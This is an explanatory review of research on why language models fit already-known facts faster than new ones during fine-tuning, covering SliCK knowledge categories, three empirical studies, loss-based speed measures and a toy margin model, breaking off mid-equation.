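# Differences in fitting speed between known and unknown examples in language-model fine-tuning

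## What does a model already know before fine-tuning, and what does fitting speed measure?

When developers train an existing language model further on a set of questions and answers, it learns to reproduce some answers after a pass or two through the set and others much later. Fitting speed describes how few passes or updates the model needs before it gives an example's target answer. Much of the difference in speed is associated with what the model already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that a model fits examples that agree with its earlier training faster than examples that state new facts.

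The researchers first determined which answers the model could already give, then measured how quickly it fitted the examples in training. Someone who wants to find out what a model knows would like to infer from fast fitting that an example was already known. The finding doesn't establish this, because even if all known examples are fitted quickly, many unknown ones could be too, for other reasons. Whether the inference holds for a single example is the open question in this subject.

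### Training, loss and decoding

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts a very large body of text well. Many of the facts in that text can then be recovered from the parameters. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One full pass through that set is an epoch. Training processes the examples in batches and updates the parameters once per batch. Gekhman and colleagues used 6,142 examples in batches of 128, or about 48 updates per epoch.

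Training adjusts a model to lower its cross-entropy loss. For a question *x* with target answer *y*, the loss is −ln *p*(*y* | *x*), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. It is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The starting probability is the probability of the target before any fine-tuning.

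A language model generates an answer by choosing tokens according to the probabilities it assigns them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 makes a token that was twice as probable as another four times as probable. A training example counts as fitted once greedy decoding gives its target answer. This test is all-or-nothing, so a target answer with a probability of 0.3 fails if a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4.

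Developers rarely train until the model fits every training example. With early stopping, they check accuracy on a separate development set after each epoch and keep the version that scored best. Gekhman and colleagues trained all their models for 50 epochs, by which point the models reproduced every training answer, but development accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs.

### Elicitation and new learning

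Fine-tuning can improve a model's answers in two ways. It can get the model to use content it already held, which is elicitation, or add content it lacked, which is new learning (some papers say "teaching" or "creation"). Test scores do not distinguish the two. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability and an absent one can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data.

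Safety evaluators, who test whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack, want to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching it. If the capability is already present, an actor with few resources may be able to elicit it with little data and computing power. If it has to be taught, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a single training example is sometimes enough.

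An evaluator who only prompts the model, without trying methods like these that need few resources, can therefore rate it as safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues for careful elicitation because it helps evaluators avoid underestimating what models can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories of the European Union's AI Code of Practice must evaluate with methods that minimise under-elicitation, and fine-tuning is one of the examples given.

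The results showing that little training can elicit a capability may not fully apply to facts, because one example of a capability can show a model how to treat a whole class of inputs. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A model that can produce all three needs perhaps one example to learn which kind the task calls for, and it can then apply this to every other sum. Learning where one town is located helps it with very few other facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, chose isolated facts for this reason, so that accuracy on one group of facts would reflect only that group.

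A language model gives some probability to almost any string of tokens, so deciding whether an answer is already present in the model requires a limit on how improbable it may be. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose accessible support, which is the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite limits on sampling, search and training. Some behaviours don't appear under greedy decoding but do appear under repeated sampling. On their account, training that makes these behaviours frequent is elicitation, however large the gain in test scores. Li and Liu claim no unique way of estimating accessible support, and they make it relative to a particular model, decoding method and budget. Anyone who wants to label examples therefore has to choose a number of tries, and the labels will depend on that choice.

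### Sorting examples with SliCK

Gekhman and colleagues made that choice in a procedure called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Their facts come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions built from Wikidata entries, such as "Where is Paris located?". They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, so they showed it the expected form of answer with a 4-shot prompt, in which four solved questions of the same kind come before the new one. For example, the question about Ron Konopka's occupation comes after four questions about other people's occupations, with answers such as film director for Nicolas Roeg and philosopher for Maurice Blondel.

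For each question, the researchers built ten such prompts, with the four solved questions chosen at random. With each prompt, they generated one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, restricted to the 40 most probable tokens, for a total of 10 greedy answers and 160 samples per question. An answer is correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. The fractions of correct greedy answers and correct samples determine the category.

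| Category | Rule | Question and correct answer | Answers from the model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Greedy: Ernest Holmes each time | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, others not | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Greedy: Belmopan with one prompt, Punta Gorda with another | 23% |
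| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sample is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas | 36% |

The first three categories together make up the known examples. The Toledo District row shows why ten prompts are used. The model answered Belmopan with one prompt and Punta Gorda with another, though the prompts differed only in the solved questions placed before the question. When Gekhman and colleagues tried fewer prompts, they misclassified more questions that the model could answer as Unknown.

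Exact matching is strict, so it rejects some correct answers. In a manual review of 100 answers that had failed the match, the researchers judged 90 wrong, 6 to be paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 to be more or less specific than the reference. To check the Unknown label, they fine-tuned the model on one set of questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on the Unknown test questions never rose above 3.2%, which suggests that the label is mostly right, though 170 draws will usually miss a fact that appears once in a thousand.

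The shares vary considerably by type of question. Fewer than 5% of the training questions that ask which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with more than half of those that ask where a person was born.

Gekhman and colleagues decided against inventing facts to get unknown examples, though it would have been simpler. If both the person and the birthplace are invented, the example is unlike most new facts, which tend to concern something that appeared in the model's pretraining data. If the person is real (say, "Barack Obama was born in London"), the example contradicts a fact the model may hold, and training on it would measure how the model overwrites old knowledge.

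Later studies classify known and unknown facts differently. Kaplan and colleagues applied SliCK to two newer model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown examples. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) studied medical codes, such as the identifier HP:0001251 for the term "ataxia". They looked for latent knowledge, meaning facts that a model misses under greedy decoding but sometimes gives when sampled. They drew 50 samples for each term at temperature 1.0 and counted a single correct identifier as enough. SliCK's WeaklyKnown category is similar, but its lower temperature of 0.5 makes improbable answers rarer, while its 160 draws give them more chances to appear. The same fact could therefore count as latent knowledge under one method and as unknown under the other.

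### Four measures of speed

Once the examples are labelled as known or unknown, the most common way to measure fitting speed is to plot each group's training accuracy per epoch. After each epoch, researchers ask the model all of its training questions and record the share of each group it answers correctly. Gekhman and colleagues used this method, as did Kaplan and colleagues, who added a third curve for held-out facts that the model knew at the start and never sees in training. A fall in that curve shows damage to old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues interpret the curve for known training examples as showing the model adapting to the question-and-answer format, because it already knew the facts.

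Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi recorded when the model fitted each example, which a group curve does not show. They used the first epoch in which the model gave the correct identifier for a term. They analyzed these times with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient relapses or dies. If *S*(*t*) is the share of facts still unlearned at epoch *t*, then *F*(*t*) = 1 − *S*(*t*) is the share learned so far, and its slope *V*(*t*) = d*F*/d*t* is the learning velocity, the share of facts learned per epoch. The method can also account for facts that the model had not learned when training ended at epoch 20. Because it records only the first success, an example that the model gets right at epoch 3 and wrong at epoch 5 still counts as learned at epoch 3, whereas a plot of training accuracy would reflect the later error.

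Epochs also aren't directly comparable between these studies. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi wrote five paraphrased prompts for each fact, so each fact appears five times per epoch, compared with once in Gekhman and colleagues' setup.

The other two measures use the loss and need no threshold for a correct answer. Loss on first exposure is the loss on an example just before the model first trains on it. Donoway and colleagues add this up over a whole dataset. From the sum they subtract what the finished model would need, on average, for the same number of fresh labels, and they call the difference excess description length (EDL):

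EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* · *L*test

Here ℓᵢ is the first-exposure loss on example *i*, and *L*test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the first-pass losses on 1,000 labels total 3,000 nats and the finished model's loss averages 1.2 nats per new label, the EDL is 3,000 − 1,000 × 1.2 = 1,800 nats. EDL estimates how much the model learned from the data that carries over to new cases, and it describes a dataset under a given training procedure. For a single example only ℓᵢ is left, and it hardly measures speed. For the first batch, ℓᵢ is exactly the negative logarithm of the starting probability. For later batches, it also reflects what the model has learned since, including the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues expect to cause a quick early drop in loss. For this reason, they recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

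The last measure is the fall in loss per update, which is the loss on an example before an update minus the loss on it afterwards. This is closest to the everyday sense of speed, but the loss can't fall by more than its starting value. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11, so the best-known examples in a dataset will look like the slowest. In batch training, the fall also includes the effect of every other example in the batch.

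These measures can rank the same two examples in opposite orders, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the right answer to question A starts at a probability of 0.30, below a wrong answer at 0.45. The right answer to question B starts at 0.02, with the rest of the probability spread over many wrong answers, none above 0.05. One pass of training raises A's right answer to 0.40, while the leading wrong answer falls to 0.42. The same pass raises B's right answer to 0.10, which makes it the most probable answer to B. A has the lower loss on first exposure, at 1.20 against 3.91, but B has the larger fall in loss, at 1.61 against 0.29. B also has the earlier epoch of first correct answer, because greedy decoding now gives the right answer to B but not to A. Treating an earlier first correct answer as a sign of prior knowledge would therefore wrongly favor B, even though A's right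 answer started out fifteen times as probable as B's.

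## How much faster do models fit examples they already know?

In the studies that measured fitting speed, models fitted known facts several times faster than new ones. The most precise figures come from Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, whose model needed an average of 2.9 epochs to learn medical codes it could sometimes produce before training and 11.4 epochs to learn codes it had never produced. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how a study defines "known", because a model can answer some "known" questions correctly before fine-tuning starts.

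### The original experiment

Gekhman and colleagues measured how new facts in the training data affect a model's answers, and examined fitting speed to explain the results. They built training sets of equal size on the same 12 kinds of fact and varied the share of Unknown questions from none to all. They fine-tuned all the parameters of PaLM 2-S on each set for 50 epochs. The main test set covered the same 12 kinds of fact but shared no questions with the training sets. A second test set covered 7 kinds of fact that never appeared in training.

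The difference in speed is clearest in the training set that was half known and half unknown. When accuracy on the development set peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model correctly answered most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It fit the known examples faster in every mixture the researchers tried. The gap is large, but they report it as curves and don't summarize it as a single ratio.

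Some of that gap exists before training. Nearly three quarters of the known questions are HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown, so the model already gives the right greedy answer to them with at least some prompts. It could fit most known examples by learning little more than to give its existing answers in the format of the training set. WeaklyKnown questions, like Unknown ones, start with no correct greedy answer. If the model still fits them faster than Unknown questions, then prior knowledge does more than supply correct greedy answers before training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment, described below, makes nearly this comparison.

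### What it costs to fit new facts

Gekhman and colleagues found that test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown training examples rose, regardless of training length. The Unknown examples might have done harm, or they might only have replaced useful known examples, since all the training sets were the same size. To find out which, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained on what remained.

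With early stopping, deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets were much less accurate than models trained on the reduced sets, and the difference grew with the share of Unknown examples.

The gap in fitting speed accounts for both results. At early stopping, the model had trained on each Unknown example 5 to 10 times but still got few of them right. It had fitted most of the known examples, which were the same in the full and reduced sets, so the models trained on the two sets had learned nearly the same things. Over the remaining 40 or so epochs, the model's test accuracy fell as it fitted the Unknown examples. Models trained only on known examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, so long training alone does not explain the drop.

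The researchers summarized the relationship with a linear regression:

Accuracy = β₀ + β_known · (N_known / |D|) + β_unknown · (N_unknown / |D|)

Here |D| is the number of training examples, and N_known and N_unknown are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. The researchers estimated the coefficients from measurements taken after every epoch on all the training sets. R² is the share of the variation in test accuracy that the equation accounts for.

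| Test questions | β₀ | β_known | β_unknown | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 kinds of fact used in training | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| 7 other kinds of fact | 36.2 | +3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

Suppose that half of a training set is known and half is Unknown, and that at early stopping the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones (percentages chosen only for illustration). The equation gives a test accuracy of 36.9 + 0.45 × 7.3 − 0.05 × 8.3, or about 39.8%. The Unknown examples lower accuracy by only 0.4 points, so deleting them at this stage would hardly matter. Once the model has fitted every example, the equation gives 36.9 + 0.5 × 7.3 − 0.5 × 8.3, or 36.4%, with the Unknown examples lowering accuracy by about 4 points.

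The second row of the table is perhaps more surprising: fitting new facts about the locations of places lowered accuracy on unrelated questions, such as who founded an organization. The effect on these questions is less than half as large, but it has the same sign and the fit is closer.

The regression is weaker evidence than the deletion experiment. Within a run, the number of fitted Unknown examples and the number of epochs rise together, so the equation alone can't show which of them lowers accuracy. The equation also treats all new facts alike, so it would give the same prediction whether 500 fitted new facts all concerned birthplaces or were spread over 12 subjects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports that models hallucinated more when one type of knowledge in the training set consisted entirely of new facts, and that unfamiliarity within a type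 mattered more than the overall share of new facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one SliCK category at a time, which shows how test accuracy depends on how well a model already knew its training examples. The table shows percent accuracy on the whole test set and on its HighlyKnown questions.

| Trained only on | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
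|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Training only on Unknown examples lowered accuracy from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% at epoch 50. The regression equation predicts a final accuracy of 36.9 − 8.3 = 28.6%, so it slightly underestimates the damage in this extreme case. Accuracy fell more on HighlyKnown questions. The model still answered 95.6% of them correctly at early stopping, but by epoch 50 it had lost about four in ten of those correct answers.

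The WeaklyKnown row doesn't fit cleanly into either the known or the unknown group. SliCK counts these examples as known, yet fitting them fully lowered the model's score on HighlyKnown questions by more than 20 points, while the same number of epochs on HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown examples lowered it by about one point or less. A fact that the model gives only occasionally when sampled seems to behave in training partly like a known fact and partly like a new one.

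### The replication on open models

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on three open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions from the same dataset, EntityQuestions. The questions covered the country a place is in, a capital city, the language of a written work and the country a work comes from.

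In the first one or two epochs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached near-perfect accuracy on the known training facts. Its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%. The model then began to fit the new facts, eventually getting 95% of them correct. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points, to 78%, and stopped falling once the model had finished learning the new facts. The two larger models followed the same pattern but lost less accuracy on held-out facts, ending at 85 to 86%, 11 to 12 points below the same models trained without new facts.

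The clean split between the stages is partly due to the choice of examples. Every known fact in this training set was HighlyKnown, so the model had almost nothing to learn about the content. The replication therefore compares only the two extremes, HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. It confirms that other model families also fit known facts before unknown ones, but it doesn't measure how quickly a model fits facts it only partly knows.

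The replication gives stronger evidence on the cause of the damage. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known facts alone, accuracy on held-out facts stayed near 96% throughout, which agrees with the earlier deletion experiment. They also avoided most of the damage while keeping the new facts, using a method called self-distillation. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then trained on the full mixture with a penalty for moving the output probabilities away from the frozen copy's. The model fitted the new facts at about the usual pace, and accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

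Under ordinary fine-tuning, learning new facts and losing held-out accuracy go together closely enough that a fall in accuracy could serve as a second sign of new learning. This sign is less useful with self-distillation, where the model learned nearly as many new facts but held-out accuracy barely fell.

The damage was worse for facts that the model knew less securely. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions outside the training set dropped from about 64% to 43%. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions, however, started at about 15 to 17% and was still 14% after training on the mixture, but fell to 4 or 5% after training on known facts alone. Fine-tuning can therefore hide weak knowledge even when the training set contains nothing new. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on facts the model recalls easily makes the harder ones less accessible. Gekhman and colleagues found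 a similar but smaller effect. At early stopping, their model trained only on HighlyKnown examples answered 9.0% of WeaklyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 12.1% for the model trained on MaybeKnown examples.

Other researchers found similar damage in larger models and in a more artificial setting. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters on 1,920 EntityQuestions facts at a time. They grouped the facts by how often the model had completed them correctly before training. When tested on the best-mastered facts of the same kinds, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 89.8% correctly after training on well-mastered facts and 72.1% after training on facts it had never completed correctly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were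 93.2% and 83.5%.

This damage appeared after one epoch, whereas Gekhman and colleagues saw little harm after 5 to 10. But comparing epochs is misleading because Ye and colleagues updated the model after every 8 examples. Their single pass through 1,920 examples took 240 updates, about as many as five epochs in the earlier experiment.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied models pretrained on facts about a set of individuals and then fine-tuned on facts about new ones. Accuracy on the old individuals fell rapidly, while the models took longer to learn about the new ones. Much of the forgetting in this setting therefore happened before the models had learned the new facts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model loses old facts only as it comes to give correct answers about new ones. Mixing old facts back into the fine-tuning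 data only partly reduced the forgetting.

### Timing individual facts

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi published the third study in January 2026. They taught Llama 3.1 8B the identifiers of 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of signs and symptoms of disease. They trained for 20 epochs using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices.

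The timing excludes the 22 of 800 terms that the model got right before training. The model got all the other terms wrong under greedy decoding, and they were grouped by whether the right identifier had ever turned up in sampling. This comparison therefore avoids the head start that inflates the gap in the other two studies, where the model could already answer many known questions before training.

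| Terms | Mean epochs until first correct answer | Peak learning velocity |
|---|---|---|
| No latent knowledge | 11.4 | 9.7% of terms per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| Latent knowledge | 2.9 | 21.1% of terms per epoch, at epoch 2 |
| Moderate: right in under 10% of samples | 3.4 | 20.5% of terms per epoch, at epoch 2 |
| High: right in at least 10% of samples | 1.0 | 27.8% of terms per epoch, at epoch 1 |

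On average, the model learned terms it had latent knowledge of about four times as fast as terms it did not. Within the first group, terms it had sampled correctly more often took about a third as long to learn as those it had sampled correctly less often. So the more often the right answer appeared in samples, the sooner the model gave it under greedy decoding.

The true gap is probably wider than the difference between the two means. By epoch 20, the model had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge but only 69.7% of the others, according to the learning curves. (The paper's discussion section gives 100% and 60%, without explaining the discrepancy.) About 30% of the terms without latent knowledge would have needed more than 20 epochs, if the model could learn them at all under these settings. An average that leaves these terms out or counts them as taking 20 epochs is therefore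 too low.

Popularity could explain part of this. Terms that appear often in medical writing are more likely to leave some trace in the model, and they might be easier to learn for other reasons too. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi therefore fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the rate at which the model learns terms at epoch *t*, counting only terms it has not yet learned. The Cox model assumes that

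*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

where *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate shared by all terms and each *x* is a property of the term, such as whether the model has latent knowledge of it. The hazard ratio for a property is e^β, the number by which the rate is multiplied when *x* goes up by one. With a hazard ratio of 2.6, if the model would learn 5% of the remaining ordinary terms in some epoch, it would learn about 13% of the remaining terms with latent knowledge.

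The paper gives the hazard ratio for latent knowledge as 2.6 in the text and 2.72 in the results table (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 3.73), a difference too small to matter. More seriously, the researchers' tests showed that the proportional-hazards assumption failed, meaning that latent knowledge did not multiply the rate by the same number in every epoch. They therefore describe the ratio as an average over the whole of training. It doesn't give the advantage in the first few epochs, which someone would need to know to interpret an early correct answer.

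Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor of how fast a term is learned, but this ranking depends on the choice of units. The ratio for latent knowledge compares terms that have it with terms that don't. The next strongest factor, the number of diseases that curators have linked to the term, has a ratio of 2.42 per standard deviation. A term two standard deviations above another on this measure would be learned at about 5.9 times the rate (2.42²), well above the ratio for latent knowledge. How often the identifier appears in medical articles also had an effect (1.44 per standard deviation), while the frequency of the term itself had no detectable effect. Popularity therefore predicts speed even among terms that look alike when sampled.

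The group with latent knowledge was also small. It must have included only about 60 of the 800 terms, because the model learned 71.9% of all terms by epoch 20, barely more than the 69.7% it learned of terms without latent knowledge. A similar calculation from the mean times suggests that only a dozen or so terms had high latent knowledge. The difference between the high and moderate terms is statistically significant, but with so few terms, the exact figure of 1.0 epochs isn't very reliable.

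Group sizes matter even more when using the speed at which the model learned a single term to judge whether it already knew that term. Learning of terms without latent knowledge peaked in epoch 4, at a rate of 9.7% per epoch. With more than 700 such terms, that is about 70 terms in one epoch, more than the whole group with latent knowledge. A term that the model first got right in epoch 4 was therefore much more likely to be one it had never produced in 50 samples. Despite the fourfold average gap in speed, the model learned many terms early without any detectable prior knowledge of them.

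In a companion experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar list for the functions of genes, and withheld 400 others. The model got 379 of the withheld terms wrong at first, and 22 of these became correct at some point during training. The 22 were concentrated among the 40 or so withheld terms for which the model had latent knowledge, and terms without it almost never became correct. Training can't have supplied the identifiers for withheld terms directly, so this looks like elicitation, in which practice on other codes brought out some that the model already half knew.

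In the same experiment, the model answered 43 of the 800 Gene Ontology terms correctly before training, but it got 24 of these wrong at least once during the 20 epochs. The hazard of such an error was about a tenth as high for terms in the training set as for withheld terms. Latent knowledge had no detectable protective effect, though 43 terms are too few to rule out a modest one.

### How far the results extend

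The next table compares the three studies by converting their epochs into updates and into the number of times the model trains on each fact.

| Study | Model | Facts in training | Exposures per fact per epoch | Updates per epoch | Known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | 6,142 | 1 | 48 | Most fitted after 5–10 epochs | Few fitted after 5–10 epochs, all by 50 |
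| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Nearly all fitted after 1–2 epochs | Fitted later, reaching 95% |
| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | Llama 3.1 8B | 800 | 5 | 125 | Mean of 2.9 epochs, for latent knowledge | Mean of 11.4 epochs |

On average, the model in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment saw a fact about 15 times before getting it right if it had latent knowledge of the fact, and about 57 times if it didn't. Kaplan and colleagues' model needed only one or two exposures for facts it knew well. Much of the difference between the two experiments must come from their settings and from Kaplan and colleagues' stricter definition of a known fact. Their learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was five times as high, and they had chosen it partly for how quickly the model learned new facts. The number of epochs a model takes to fit an example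 therefore means little without a comparison to other examples in the same run.

Within each run, the model fit known examples faster than unknown ones. The result held under full fine-tuning and LoRA, for general knowledge and medical codes, and with two ways of determining what the model knew. This is fairly good evidence that prior knowledge is associated with faster fitting for isolated facts with short answers.

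All three studies used facts with short answers, such as a name or a code, and none timed the fitting of long answers. A short answer is either right or wrong, but a model can explain something correctly in many wordings, so checking for an exact match with the training text would mostly measure whether the model had reproduced its wording. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with written responses. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak, so forgetting also occurs with more realistic data. But they did not measure how quickly the model fitted responses whose content it already knew.

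These experiments also don't cover skills, which are what safety evaluators most need to judge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi note that their method needs a definite event, the first correct answer, and that multi-step reasoning or multi-step use of software tools has no single criterion of success. How fast a model fits one example of a skill also depends on the rest of the training set, because learning one example can help with many others.

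The models were also small by current standards. Two of the studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and PaLM 2-S was the middle of five sizes in a model family from 2023. Ye and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they trained for a single epoch and compared accuracy afterwards, so their results don't show how long new facts take to fit. A frontier model might fit new facts in so few epochs that counting epochs would no longer distinguish them from known ones. It might also know so many of the facts in ordinary datasets that few unknown examples would be left to compare.

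## Why are known examples fitted faster?

A model might fit known examples sooner because their answers start closer to being its top choice. Training on other examples might also improve its accuracy on known ones, mainly by teaching it how to answer, or fitting known examples might require changing fewer parts of the network than storing a new fact does. All three could happen in the same training run. Training curves alone can't separate them, because accuracy on known examples would rise first in each case.

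### A shorter distance to the target

The effect of the starting point is easiest to see in a toy model that chooses between two answers. The target has probability *p* and the wrong answer has probability 1 − *p*. The margin is the logarithm of the odds in favor of the target:

*m* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The margin *m* is negative when the wrong answer is more probable than the target and zero when they are equally probable. Greedy decoding produces the target once *m* is above zero, so fitting an example means raising *m* from its starting value *m*₀ to above zero.

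The loss is −ln *p*, and its slope with respect to *m* is −(1 − *p*). Each small training step therefore raises the margin in proportion to 1 − *p*. The push is strong when the model is nearly sure of the wrong answer and fades as the model becomes sure of the target. Kaplan and colleagues derive the same factor for a model with many possible answers. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, which is known as gradient flow, the margin follows

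d*m*/d*t* = *k*(1 − *p*)

where *t* is the amount of training and *k* measures how strongly training on an example moves that example's own margin. Since 1 − *p* = 1/(1 + e^*m*), this rearranges to (1 + e^*m*) d*m* = *k* d*t*. Integrating both sides gives

*m* + e^*m* = *m*₀ + e^(*m*₀) + *kt*

The left side equals 1 when *m* is zero, so the time needed to fit the example is (1 − *m*₀ − e^(*m*₀))/*k*. The table gives this time for four starting probabilities. Its last two columns show how fast the loss and the probability change at the start.

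| Starting probability | Starting margin | Time to reach *p* = 0.5 | Initial fall in loss | Initial rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 2.14/*k* | 0.64*k* | 0.128*k* |
| 0.02 | −3.89 | 4.87/*k* | 0.96*k* | 0.019*k* |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 7.91/*k* | 1.00*k* | 0.001*k* |
| 0.000001 | −13.82 | 14.82/*k* | 1.00*k* | 0.000001*k* |

An answer that starts at a probability of 0.001 takes 3.7 times as long to fit as one that starts at 0.2, although the two examples differ only in where they start. The answer that starts at 0.001 needs 5.77/*k* to reach 0.2. Greedy decoding doesn't show this progress, because the model gives the wrong answer throughout.

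For improbable answers, each tenfold drop in starting probability adds about 2.3/*k* to the fitting time, so the toy model predicts that fitting times vary widely among unknown facts. SliCK will usually label an answer as Unknown whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, but in the model the less probable answer takes nearly twice as long to fit.

Distance alone could produce the fourfold gap that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured between medical codes with and without latent knowledge. The toy model gives that ratio if codes with latent knowledge typically start at a probability of 0.05 and the others at about one in 1.6 million, which isn't absurd for a seven-digit identifier. But 50 samples per code can't measure a probability that small. The starting value can therefore be chosen to fit the gap, so the match is weak evidence that distance explains it.

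Measured by loss, the unknown example is fitted faster. A small rise in the margin lowers the loss by 1 − *p* times as much, so the loss falls at a rate of *k*(1 − *p*)². At the start, this rate is 1.00*k* for the unknown answer, which has a probability of 0.001, and 0.64*k* for the known answer, which has a probability of 0.2. After 1/*k* of training, the loss has fallen by 1.00 nats on the unknown example and 0.54 on the known one. But the probability of the unknown answer is only 0.0027, while that of the known answer is 0.34. Doubling a probability lowers the loss by 0.69 nats whether it goes from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.2 to 0.4, but only the second change brings the answer close to being the most likely one.

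The toy model includes only one wrong answer. With many, a target can become the most likely answer at a probability well below 0.5, so the model may fit some unknown examples sooner than the table implies. The toy model also leaves out the effect of the optimizer. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. If that rescaling removed the factor 1 − *p*, the margin would rise at a steady rate and the ratio between the two examples would be 5.0 (6.91/1.39) instead of 3.7. Adam rescales the combined gradient of a whole batch, so neither ratio applies exactly.

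The most doubtful simplification is treating *k* as constant. *k* is the learning rate times the squared length of the margin's gradient with respect to the parameters, and that gradient can change as the parameters change. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies fine-tuning under a constraint that makes the model behave almost as a linear function of its parameters, in which case the quantity corresponding to *k* stays constant. It points out that earlier work assumed ordinary fine-tuning comes close to this but didn't measure how close. The other two explanations are reasons why *k* might also differ between two examples in the same run.

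### Help from other examples

The toy model trains on one example by itself. In real training, every update changes the parameters that the model uses for all of its answers, so practice on one question can raise or lower the margin of another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyze these side effects. Suppose that the model takes one training step on an example with input *x*ᵤ and target *y*ᵤ. For small steps, the log-probabilities it gives for some other input *x*ₒ change by about

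Δ log π(*y* | *x*ₒ) ≈ −*η* · *A*(*x*ₒ) · *K*(*x*ₒ, *x*ᵤ) · *G*(*x*ᵤ, *y*ᵤ)

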